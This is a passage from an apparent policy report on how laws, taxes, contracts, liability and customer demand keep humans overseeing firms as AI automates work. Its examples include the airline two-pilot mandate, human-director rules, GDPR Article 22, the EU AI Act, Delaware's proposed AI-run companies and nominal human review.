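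Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then test six remedies. A universal basic income gives people more to spend, but it does not change what a firm gains by replacing one more worker, so firms automate just as much. A tax on profits does not reduce automation either, because it takes the same percentage of profit whatever the firm decides, so the most profitable decision stays the same. Retraining helps to the extent that displaced workers find well-paid jobs and keep spending. Giving workers a share of profits also helps, because some of the money returns to the industry as sales, but no firm would choose to do this. Neither retraining nor profit sharing normally removes all of the excess automation.

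Agreements among firms work only if everyone joins. If five of the ten firms in the example agreed to maximize their joint profit, they would automate 52.5 percent of their work instead of 66.5 percent, still well above the best level of 35 percent. Each of the five could also earn more by breaking the agreement, and the others would have trouble checking how much work that firm had automated.

Only a tax on each automated task fully corrects excess automation. It charges a firm for the sales its rivals lose when it automates, which comes to 31.5 percent of a wage when there are ten firms. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, and the tax could then fall as more displaced workers found good jobs. To collect the tax, officials would need to know how much work each firm has automated. The tax would have to be higher if AI produced more per task than a worker, because firms would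 then automate partly to take customers from one another.

The model is theoretical and uses assumed numbers, so it is not an estimate for any real industry. Its measure of losses counts money rather than goods, so it leaves out the benefit to people who can buy more with the same income if AI raises output and prices fall. The result also depends heavily on how quickly displaced workers recover their pay. If their new jobs paid better than the old ones, firms would automate too little.

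The model also covers only the replacement of workers, not the loss of oversight. Dismissing a few reviewers hardly affects what an industry's customers can spend, so firms would have almost no reason to regret it under the model's mechanism. A related argument may still apply. If every board that gives up its check-ins makes the economy slightly harder for people to steer, each firm bears only a small part of that harm, and voluntary restraint would fail for the same reason as in the model. But the size of the harm, and of any tax on it, would have to be estimated some other way.

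A tax on automated jobs could largely miss the firms that people no longer oversee. Suppose one company with sixty employees replaces fifty-eight of them and keeps two who can stop any important decision. Another company of the same size replaces only the two employees who could overrule its software and keeps the fifty-eight who carry out the software's instructions. The first company would pay 29 times as much tax as the second, even though it is the only one people still oversee.

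## Airline pilots as a human role required by law

A government can require firms to keep a person in a particular role instead of taxing automation. Airline pilots are the standard example. Software can fly an airliner for most of a trip and airlines compete hard on price, but every American airliner still carries at least two pilots.

### Why no airline gains by removing a pilot

The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires American airlines to fly with at least two pilots, one in command and the other second in command. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, showed the same wording in February 2026. Smaller commercial aircraft must have a second pilot if they have ten or more passenger seats, according to eCFR's *Composition of flight crew*. The European Union requires two pilots on every commercial jet and on any other commercial airplane with more than nine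 passenger seats, according to its aviation safety agency, EASA.

Every airline has to hire these pilots, so no airline competes with a rival that saves money by flying without them. Passengers pay for the pilots through higher fares, just as buyers pay in the earlier example of compulsory reviewers. The only alternatives that become more attractive are those the rule doesn't cover, such as trains and video calls.

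The cost to passengers is modest. American Airlines had roughly 16,000 pilots in 2024 and operating costs of about $51.6 billion. The median American airline pilot earned about $227,000 that year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If benefits and the higher pay at large airlines brought the average cost to $300,000, American's pilots cost it $4.8 billion, or 9 percent of its operating costs. At $400,000 each, the share would be 12 percent. Halving the number of pilots would save about 5 or 6 percent, or $14 to $19 on a $300 ticket.

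For a single airline, though, the saving would be large relative to its profit. American's operating profit in 2024 was about $2.6 billion, and on these assumptions half of its pilots cost at least $2.4 billion. If only one airline were allowed to fly with one pilot, it could nearly double its profit, or cut fares until its rivals lost money. If every airline were allowed to, competition would force them to pass most of the saving on to passengers. Airlines can easily bear the mandate mainly because it also applies to their rivals.

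### From five people in the cockpit to two

The law has protected the second pilot but not the rest of the cockpit crew. A long-distance airliner of the late 1940s could carry five people in its cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Airlines stopped needing radio operators once voice radio replaced Morse code and pilots could speak to the ground themselves. They stopped needing navigators as electronic systems began to calculate an aircraft's position. Flight engineers, who managed the engines and the fuel, electrical and hydraulic systems, lasted longest.

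American regulators set a minimum crew for each type of aircraft, based partly on the workload of navigation and communication and on how far automatic systems can deal with a failure. Better automation can therefore reduce the minimum, but a separate rule requires airlines to use at least two pilots.

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest American pilots' union, slowed the removal of flight engineers from cockpits. The first Boeing 737s of the late 1960s were far more automated than earlier airliners. According to ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard*, Boeing still required a third crew member, partly because of the union's policy.

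The dispute peaked over the DC-9-80, a McDonnell Douglas jet that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved for a crew of two in August 1980. ALPA objected. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that an agreement with the union averted a walkout on March 2, 1981, and led to a presidential task force. The task force reviewed the FAA's decision. Its chairman, John McLucas, had once run the agency, and the other two members came from NASA and the Air Force.

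Both sides had money at stake, since a third crew member meant jobs for union members and wages for the airlines to pay. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) nevertheless judged in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* that both were sincere about safety. ALPA and the flight engineers' union argued that a third person could watch for other aircraft, relieve overloaded pilots and help if one of them fell ill. They also complained that the FAA had not measured mental workload or tested the aircraft with ordinary airline pilots. Manufacturers, airlines and some other pilots replied that automation had removed most of the third person's work, and that someone with little to do could get bored and distract the others. Individual pilots tended to trust the crew size they were used to.

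The task force could draw on about fifteen years of experience with two-person jets, which made 42 percent of scheduled passenger departures in 1980. American airlines had no fatal accidents in more than four million passenger flights that year, with either two or three crew members, so the year's record did little to show which was safer. The roughly 1.7 million flights with two-person crews were also too few to rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, a fatal accident rate as high as one in 560,000. But accident rates had fallen sharply as two-person jets spread, and the task force also studied workloads, flew as observers and held ten days of public hearings.

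In July 1981 a presidential task force unanimously concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely, and that the same was potentially true of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, then in development. It found that a third crew member would not be justified on safety grounds. Flight engineers disappeared from new airliners, although the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a well-organized union, had been ready to strike over the issue. ALPA now describes the two-person crew as rigorously tested and proven safe.

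### One pilot at the controls during cruise

Aircraft makers now want to let one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, an arrangement they call extended minimum-crew operations. Long flights currently carry extra pilots so that crew members can take turns resting, and the makers hope to reduce that number. Under a more distant proposal, a single pilot would fly the entire flight.

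Airbus and Dassault, which would sell the aircraft, argue that letting one pilot fly alone during cruise would ease pilot shortages and give crews more rest, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*. Candidate aircraft include the Airbus A350 and potentially Boeing's 787 and 777X, AviTrader reported. Some airlines support the idea, according to *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, a press release from the International Transport Workers' Federation, which opposes it. Airlines have a less obvious long-term interest in the change than manufacturers do, because an airline would keep its savings only until its rivals bought similar aircraft.

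The international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) oppose the plan, which threatens some of their members' jobs. In August 2025 they presented a paper, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards. They called the plan an attempt to cut labor costs, but also predicted that it would raise airlines' costs. They argued more persuasively that new pilots learn by working beside experienced ones and would learn less if one of the two were asleep.

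EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether a lone pilot in cruise could be as safe as two. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on earlier literature, interviews with industry, a large survey and two simulator experiments in which one pilot left the cockpit for 150 minutes at a time.

A pilot may fall ill while flying alone as the other sleeps. In a simulation study, a colleague took an average of 90 seconds to notice a pilot's illness. Cameras and heart-rate sensors are not yet as reliable as a colleague, who can spot sweating or illogical inputs and ask questions, especially when a pilot is only partly impaired. The sleeping pilot may need up to 35 minutes to recover fully after waking. In one experiment, newly woken pilots had to stay out of all decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants found this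 hard to follow. The lone pilot would also have to stay belted in for two hours or more, and healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet breaks.

Nobody would check the lone pilot's decisions. In one scenario, a pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned. In a more favorable result, crews handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest, but few pilots took part, and the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

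EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that a lone pilot in cruise is as safe as two. The headline of AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) overstates this finding. The researchers could not judge how well some planned systems would work because manufacturers had not given them the details. But whoever wants a smaller crew must prove it is as safe, so a lack of evidence was enough to keep the second pilot.

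The savings are also doubtful. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' flying and duty hours, and they saw no sign of that. Airlines would also have to pay for new equipment and training.

### What regulators have decided since

EASA had considered allowing a single pilot to fly during cruise as early as 2027. In January 2025 it postponed the decision to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). It has since focused on "smart cockpits," which would reduce pilots' workload and monitor their alertness, but must first be proven on flights with two pilots. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists even the smart-cockpit rulemaking as on hold.

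Work on AI in the cockpit continues. The same plan schedules the first decisions on trustworthy AI for 2027, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes demonstrations of cockpit systems in Cologne in September. However, Airbus's Dragonfly automation project may remain at the research stage for years without regulators' support, according to *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* (Dubois). The pilots' union ALPA warned in its *RCO Update* (2025) that the pressure for smaller crews had not ended.

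In September 2026, the FAA withdrew an exemption that for 40 years had let a single pilot fly certain older Cessna Citation business jets in the United States. There are about 1,250 of these jets, according to Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*. The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance," as Godlewski (2026) reported in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*. A month later, the FAA's administrator supported looking for a way to restore single-pilot flights, perhaps with extra training and modified aircraft, according to Daleo (2026), in *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*. The National Business Aviation Association, which represents companies that use such jets, had pressed for this. Citations are not airliners, but the case shows that regulators can require a second pilot again after decades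 of allowing flights with one.

The American two-pilot rule also covers large cargo airlines, whose crashes can kill people on the ground. Removing pilots might seem easiest at these airlines because they have no passengers to reassure, and EASA's 2026 plan mentions completely autonomous cargo aircraft as an emerging development. But exempting cargo airlines would end the equal burden in the freight market, because passenger airlines, which sell freight space in their holds, would still pay for two pilots while cargo airlines paid for none.

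### What has held the mandate up

An airliner crash can kill many people at once and makes news worldwide. Regulators therefore demand proof that a smaller crew would be equally safe before they allow it, and gathering that proof takes a long time. To show from accident records alone that flights with smaller crews have fewer than one fatal accident per 5 million, airlines would need about 15 million such flights without a fatal accident. Simulators and engineering analysis can provide some evidence sooner, but with less certainty.

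Pilots are also well organized and hard to replace at short notice. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined their campaign, acting on a resolution from unions that represent nearly 16.5 million workers. The federation's concern extends beyond pilots, since its *Safety Starts With 2* presents smaller flight crews as the start of job cuts across aviation. Passengers seem to agree with the pilots. ALPA's *Two Pilots on the Flight Deck Keep the Skies Safe* cites a finding that 80 percent of people polled want two pilots. Some of them might still buy a cheaper ticket on a single-pilot flight, but the mandate prevents airlines from offering one.

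An airline cannot avoid the pilot mandate just by moving its headquarters, because its aircraft have to land in countries that apply it. AVweb reported that letting one pilot fly alone during cruise would need approval from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

Judging by the history of flight engineers, the most important of these conditions is probably that no machine has proved it can notice a pilot's illness and catch a pilot's errors as well as a second pilot can. Flight engineers also had a union, a job in which mistakes could kill, and wages that were a modest part of an airline's costs, but they lost their place on new aircraft once regulators concluded from the evidence that two people were enough. Unions and international rules could still delay the second pilot's removal for years after such a machine exists.

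The table gives a rough judgment of how far other kinds of firm share the conditions that protect pilots.

| Condition | Airline | Insurance office | Factory | Trading firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are visible and deadly | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes | No, though losses can be huge |
| Regulators demand proof before people leave | Yes | Rarely | For some dangerous processes | Rarely |
| People in the role are organized | Strongly | Weakly | In some countries and industries | Hardly at all |
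| Customers want a person | Yes | For some disputed claims | Rarely | Rarely |
| International rules prevent escape | Largely | No | No | Partly |
| The person costs little | About a tenth of costs for all pilots | Depends on how much people review | Usually, for a few supervisors | Low pay relative to sums traded, but costly delay |

A chemical plant that could poison a nearby town is the business most similar to an airline. Most offices are much less similar, because their mistakes tend to harm people one at a time, and nobody may connect a thousand wrongly rejected insurance claims with the software that rejected them. A factory also differs from an airline because it can move production to a country with looser rules and ship the goods back.

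The main difference between the trading firm and the airline is how much delay hurts them. A second pilot adds wages but does not slow the aircraft, and faster software will not shorten the flight to Tokyo by much. A person who has to approve each trade could miss the price. A law requiring human approval would therefore have to cover every competing trader, including those abroad, or the firms that obeyed it would lose business to those that did not.

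### What a pilot decides

Automation already does most of the flying. An Airbus A350 has taxied, taken off and landed by itself while two pilots kept their hands just above the controls, according to FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*. Pilots still decide how to avoid a storm, what to do about a failing engine and where to divert, and a captain can refuse to take off. Such decisions are rare, but passengers' lives may depend on them.

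The law can more easily require pilots to be present than keep them alert. According to Daleo (2026), in *Survey*, more than three-quarters of some 7,200 pilots in a European Cockpit Association survey reported "microsleeps." The share is uncertain because the pilots were describing their own behavior and the association represents pilots and campaigns on fatigue. A second pilot helps because two pilots are less likely to nod off at once than one pilot is to nod off alone. Reviewers in an office could just as easily be present without paying attention, and an inspector would find that harder to detect than an empty seat.

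Even an alert captain oversees a flight, not the airline. Suppose software sets an airline's fares, chooses its routes, orders its aircraft and writes its schedules, and no manager can overrule it. Captains could still reject a fuel load or turn back because of a storm, but they could not stop the software from closing a route or borrowing $5 billion for new aircraft. The airline would employ thousands of pilots and obey the two-pilot rule on every flight, yet people would not oversee the firm. Its pilots could strike to change a decision, but that would ground the whole airline.

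## Other laws and contracts that require a person in the firm

Most laws that require a person in a business, like the two-pilot rule, do little to regulate who runs it. Some require a person to answer for the firm. Others require a person to make a certain kind of decision, supervise a machine, or just be present while it works. The table shows how much a firm could hand over to software without visibly breaking each kind of rule.

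| What the person must do | Examples | What the firm could still leave to software |
|---|---|---|
| Answer for the firm | Company directors in Delaware and the United Kingdom | Every decision, if the directors approve whatever the software proposes |
| Decide | EU rules on automated decisions about people, American state laws on denying health claims | Prices, investments, suppliers and strategy |
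| Supervise a machine | The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | Everything the Act does not class as high-risk |
| Be present | American train crews, East Coast dockworkers | All of the management |

### Directors who must be people

Delaware, the legal home of many of the largest American companies, requires a corporation to have a board of one or more directors, "each of whom shall be a natural person." *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) reports that directors must be natural persons throughout the United States. The United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person, so companies can fill the other seats.

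Since November 2025, new British directors have also had to prove their identity to the companies register. That check can catch invented directors, but not real ones who make no decisions. In 1999 an English court disqualified a resident of Sark, an island in the English Channel, who had been a director of more than a thousand British companies. Each company had the human director that the law now requires, but nobody could have overseen them all.

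The American rule also covers only corporations, so a limited liability company (LLC) needs no board. Fagan describes the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's method, in which someone forms an LLC, adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a program specifies, and then withdraws. A model law for American states dissolves an LLC that has had no members for 90 consecutive days, but founders can opt out of this. Fagan thinks that existing law probably prohibits companies without human managers, and that an LLC is the most likely way around the prohibition.

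### Bills to permit companies without human managers

Delaware may soon offer a more open route. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) propose a new kind of company for AI agents, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). John Nay runs the company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. They want to test the AIC in a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which the state suspends selected rules for the companies it admits.

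The Delaware House of Representatives' June draft of *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) defines an AIC's manager as an AI agent that the AIC's owner has chosen to run the business. Such an agent pursues set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention." An AIC whose owner never steps in and whose machines do all the work would therefore be a lawful, fully automated firm.

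The draft still requires several people to be involved with the company. Its sole owner must name an individual to act for the owner. The agent who receives its legal papers must have a person in a Delaware office during business hours. Applicants must swear that they can shut the AI down, and the company must hold a minimum amount of cash set by the secretary of state. A committee would decide which applicants to admit. It would have ten voting members, including the attorney general and the chief justice, and four legislators without a vote. These people can answer for the company or end it, but none of them has to review its daily activities.

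The sandbox would last 30 months and could supply some of the evidence that earlier trials of AI-run businesses lacked. But the draft exempts the companies' records from public inspection, and the committee would have to publish only a final report. Transparency was still unsettled in November, when Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, described the state as still considering the law. In October, James Comer, chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, had written to Delaware's governor to request documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

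On May 29, 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to overhaul company law, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The bill would create a "non-human corporation" that is run by AI agents or robots and does not need human shareholders. But The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) found that even the most autonomous version would need a human legal representative for acts that require a person's signature, a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, and a human compliance officer wherever rules against money laundering apply.

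The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that autonomous firms would leave nobody clearly accountable. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins adds that a human executive fears both prison and bankruptcy, while an AI system can face only something like bankruptcy. The office of Argentina's president (Presidencia de la Nación) replied to Harari that autonomous firms would face the same penalties as companies whose human managers do wrong, and that a victim is better off with a company to sue than with nothing. That is a fair answer when the company has money. But fines also deter wrongdoing by making owners lose money, which cannot happen in a company without shareholders.

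### Decisions that a person must make

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on her. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. A firm may still fully automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, she can contest the decision and demand that a human review it.

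Firms can try to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who does nothing, but courts have resisted this. In April 2023, an appeals court in Amsterdam found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating drivers' accounts. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, even though someone at the lender makes the final choice.

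In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. The change would have let firms call full automation necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be written as a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had settled their position on the wider package in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not. The existing article applies until the two agree on a new law.

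Some American states have passed narrower rules. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a doctor or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually and use independent judgment. A broader California bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers, but the governor vetoed it in October 2025.

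All of these rules concern decisions about individuals. An insurer could obey them and still let software set its premiums, invest its reserves and decide which towns to stop serving. Shareholders who ask why the company bought another business might not reach a person, even though customers who appeal a refused claim would.

### Machines that a person must supervise

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many that firms use to hire staff or judge whether someone can repay a loan. The makers of these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the temptation to trust it too much, disregard its output and stop it. A firm that uses such a system must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

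The Act does not generally require a person to approve each result, so a firm could have one employee watch a dashboard that covers thousands of decisions. One exception is identifying people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits. In that case, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments came into force six days earlier (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The high-risk rules will now start on December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028, for those built into products such as machinery, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists human oversight among the delayed duties. Firms therefore have 16 more months to build stand-alone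 systems without the overseers, and those that do will have a reason to lobby for another delay.

### People who must be present

In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration required at least two crew members on most American trains. It made exceptions for some smaller railroads and let others apply to use one-person crews if they could show it was safe. Most large railroads already used two people under their union contracts, so the rule mainly stopped them from negotiating a switch to one-person crews. Railroads soon challenged the rule in court.

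The agency had taken the opposite view in 2019, when it withdrew a similar proposal because it saw too little evidence that one-person crews were more dangerous, and tried to stop states from passing their own crew rules. A federal appeals court threw out that decision in 2021. The evidence had changed little by 2024, but a railroad that wanted a smaller crew then had to justify it, as an aircraft maker does.

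The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, has a contract with port employers that bans fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery "devoid of human interaction." The union struck for three days in October 2024, with automation as one of the main disputes, and the contract that followed kept the ban until September 30, 2030. Employers can introduce partly automated machines if they agree with the union on staffing. A crane that stacks containers automatically can comply if an operator in an office takes over for the last few feet.

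Like an airline captain, a conductor can stop a trip but has no say in the company's other decisions. The dockworkers have more influence because they can close a port, but they have used that influence to protect jobs and pay and have not sought to review the terminal managers' decisions.

### When the required person only signs

Governments relied on human reviewers well before today's AI systems, often to reassure people about software that made mistakes. In a 2022 paper, the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty software seem acceptable and shift blame from the officials who bought it to the employee who uses it. Green proposed that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works,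 and get public approval, before it adopts an algorithm.

The simplest reason a review becomes nominal is that the reviewer has too little time. In 2023 *ProPublica* reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of software that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, so they could not have read the patients' files. That came to about 100 hours in all, whereas ten minutes a claim would have taken 50,000 hours, or full-time work for more than 150 doctors over the two months. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine procedures and did not deny anyone care.

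Reviewers who have time may still follow the system's advice. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy on hiring and lending decisions, and they were as likely to follow advice from a system that discriminated as from one designed to be fair. In a 2025 experiment at the University of Washington, 528 people chose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. They followed the recommendations about 90 percent of the time when these were severely biased by race. The participants were found online and had no career at stake, so experienced recruiters might do better, but the study of European professionals offers little evidence of that.

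One case from real work is encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect see a risk score for each family. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. The staff had talked to the callers and could look up a family's history, so they could check the score against their own information, and they had the authority to overrule it. A reviewer who sees only the machine's summary lacks that information and has little reason to object.

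Company boards are in an especially weak position. A board that meets four times a year depends on papers that somebody else writes. If software writes them, recommends each decision and drafts the minutes, the directors can vote on everything and still have no way to tell a good proposal from a bad one. British law requires directors to exercise independent judgment. It also treats a person whose instructions the board habitually follows as a "shadow director" with many of the same duties, but software cannot be one because it is not a legal person. The right to sue a director for failing in these duties belongs mainly to the company, and its board is unlikely to sue itself, so the first person to investigate is often the liquidator, after the company has failed.

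Some newer rules set criteria for genuine human review. Under California's privacy regulations, which apply to automated decisions from January 2027, a person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. An inspector can check her authority from a job description. Her analysis is harder to check, because a reviewer who approves everything may be careless or may be reviewing a system that makes very few errors. Inspectors could plant known errors and count how many the reviewer corrects, as a firm can with its own reviewers, but none of the laws described here requires this.

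### Whether boards will stop overseeing

Fagan predicts that directors' oversight will fade even if the law still requires directors. Fagan's example is a company whose software prepares tax returns and updates itself when the tax code changes. At first the board must decide whether human specialists should check the updates. Once the software is better than the specialists, the directors can meet their legal duties without that check, just as an accountant isn't expected to redo a calculator's sums by hand. They only need to make sure the software stays ahead of people, which might mean just confirming that the latest version is installed. As machines overtake people at more tasks, including monitoring, the board has less and less to do, and Fagan considers this outcome a matter of time.

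The legal part of this argument is sound but incomplete. Delaware's courts let directors rely on subordinates in good faith, and nothing obvious stops a board from relying on software in the same way. But the courts have become stricter about the few risks that matter most. In 1963 Delaware's Supreme Court excused directors who had no system for detecting illegal price-fixing by their employees, because they had no reason for suspicion. In 1996 a Delaware court said that boards should make sure such a system exists. In 2019 the Supreme Court let a lawsuit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had killed three people, because its board apparently had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. The court did not excuse the board from monitoring on the grounds that Blue Bell's managers knew far more about making ice cream than its directors did.

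These duties are nevertheless easy to satisfy. A shareholder who sues generally has to show bad faith, and a board that receives a safety report every quarter has usually done enough. If software writes the report, boards could keep meeting the requirement for a monitoring system even after people stop understanding that system, without any change to Delaware's statutes.

The calculator is a weaker comparison because a sum has one right answer, which anyone can confirm with a second calculator. A decision to close a factory depends on what the owners want and on events years away, and software can forecast those events better than people while pursuing a goal the owners would reject. A person who errs in 5 cases out of 100 can also be a useful check on a machine that errs in 1, provided she can spot the machine's errors at a reasonable cost. She becomes redundant only if she misses those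 errors too or rejects too many good decisions.

Fagan leaves the board one task, which is to check that the software is still better than human specialists, but the directors need specialists to compare it with. After ten years without any, they would have to take the vendor's word for it or ask another program. A careful board would keep a small team of specialists working on a sample of cases, and Fagan gives no reason why it would have to stop. Competition might force the board to cut the team, but that would be because of the team's cost, not because the software is better.

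Fagan's prediction therefore seems right for routine work with checkable answers, but unproven for decisions about a company's purpose. Fagan also suggests that firms could spin off the parts that run on fixed rules into separate companies. A board might then oversee a small parent company well but know little about the many subsidiaries that do the business.

### Liability and insurance

A firm that expects to pay for its machines' mistakes may keep a person in charge even if no law or contract requires it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave the passenger wrong information about discounts for bereaved travelers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

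Insurers can charge for such risks in annual premiums. Suppose an insurer expects claims of $150,000 a year against a firm that lets software act alone and $50,000 against one that has a reviewer. If premiums follow expected claims, a reviewer who costs $60,000 a year saves the firm $100,000 in premiums. An insurer can also make a person's involvement a condition of coverage. Policies against payment fraud often cover a transfer to a changed bank account only if an employee first phoned the supplier to confirm the change.

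Unlike a mandate, this protection weakens as the software improves. If better software cuts both kinds of claim by 90%, keeping the reviewer saves the firm only $10,000 in premiums, which gives it a reason to dismiss her. Insurers may also refuse to cover AI at all. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A large company without cover has more reason to be careful, since it would pay for any harm itself. A small company can lose no more than it is worth, so the minimum capital that Delaware sets for an AIC would matter a great deal to anyone who deals with such a company.

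Liability can also preserve jobs that provide little real oversight. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely control fails. If a firm keeps a reviewer in order to have someone to blame, the reviewer can sign approvals without understanding them, so a low-paid, hurried reviewer serves the firm's purpose as well as a good one.

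### Mandates that ended and mandates that lasted

Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 required a person carrying a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of a steam vehicle on the road. This kept the vehicle to walking pace, which removed most of the reason to use one. Parliament exempted lighter vehicles from such restrictions in 1896, as motor cars were arriving.

American railroads long employed firemen to tend the boilers of steam locomotives. Diesel engines had no boiler fire, but union agreements and some state laws kept the firemen on board for years. In 1963 an arbitration board set up by Congress let railroads eliminate about 90 percent of the firemen's jobs on freight trains and in rail yards, mostly as firemen left. On the West Coast docks, the union agreed in 1960 to give employers wide freedom to mechanize in return for about $29 million in pensions and guaranteed pay.

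Gas stations make a closer comparison, because two states had almost the same rule. New Jersey banned drivers from pumping their own gas in 1949, and Oregon followed in 1951. Oregon let rural drivers serve themselves from 2018, suspended the ban during emergencies, and in 2023 allowed self-service statewide, though stations in populous counties must still staff some of their pumps. New Jersey has kept its ban, and in a 2022 Rutgers poll nearly three-quarters of residents said they preferred having someone else pump their gas. Both states had access to the same technology, which had been used safely elsewhere for decades. But Oregon's exceptions had let residents try self-service before the statewide change, and New Jersey made no such exceptions.

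These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a mandate is most likely to end when the required person slows the machine down. The red flag requirement took away nearly all of a car's advantage, while a gas station attendant adds a few cents to the price of a gallon at every station in the state. It also matters whether people still believe the role has a purpose. Few outside the union thought a diesel locomotive needed a fireman, but many passengers want a second pilot. Exceptions weaken a rule by producing evidence that nothing terrible happens without it, which is one reason to take Delaware's 30-month sandbox seriously. A contractual requirement can end even if neither side changes its mind about the role, because a union entitled to keep its members' jobs can agree to give them up in exchange for compensation.

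By these standards, a law requiring people to approve a firm's important decisions would be vulnerable from the start. It would slow the firm down, more so as the machines got faster, and its benefits would be hard to see in any one company. A law limited to rare, large decisions, such as mergers or loans above a certain size, would cause much less delay and might last longer.

Foreign competition limits the effect of these laws. A mandate works best for services that firms must provide locally or that regulators can control at the point of sale. Article 22, for example, covers an American lender that offers loans to households in Lyon as well as a French bank there. But no EU rule requires a person to approve the important decisions of a foreign factory that ships toys to Lyon, and a European toy maker under such a rule would have to compete with that factory. Rules that require human directors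 are the easiest to escape. If Argentina passes its bill, a software company could register there and sell to customers in Delaware without a human director in either place.

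## Whether buyers pay more for human work

Where no law requires a person, a firm may still keep one if customers will pay more for human work. This premium protects oversight only if it covers the firm's extra costs compared with automated rivals and would disappear if the firm dismissed its overseers. A diner who leaves a large tip values her waiter, but she may not care whether a person approved the restaurant's lease.

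### Why buyers want a person

People want human work for different reasons, and better machines would undermine only some of them.

| Reason | Example | If machines did the work better |
|---|---|---|
| Believed quality | A patient thinks a doctor makes fewer mistakes | Fades as patients learn otherwise |
| Effort and care | A mother treasures a scarf because her son knitted it | Lasts |
| The maker's story | A collector wants a war painting by someone who fought | Lasts |
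| Status and rarity | A guest wants the only jacket of its kind | Lasts, unless machine-made things can also seem rare |
| Personal contact | A widower looks forward to talking with his barber | Lasts, unless he comes to enjoy a machine's company as much |
| Trust | A client wants an adviser who could lose her license | Weakens as machines build up good records |
| Moral objection to AI | A reader boycotts software trained on writers' work without permission | Lasts until the grievance ends, for example if the writers are paid |

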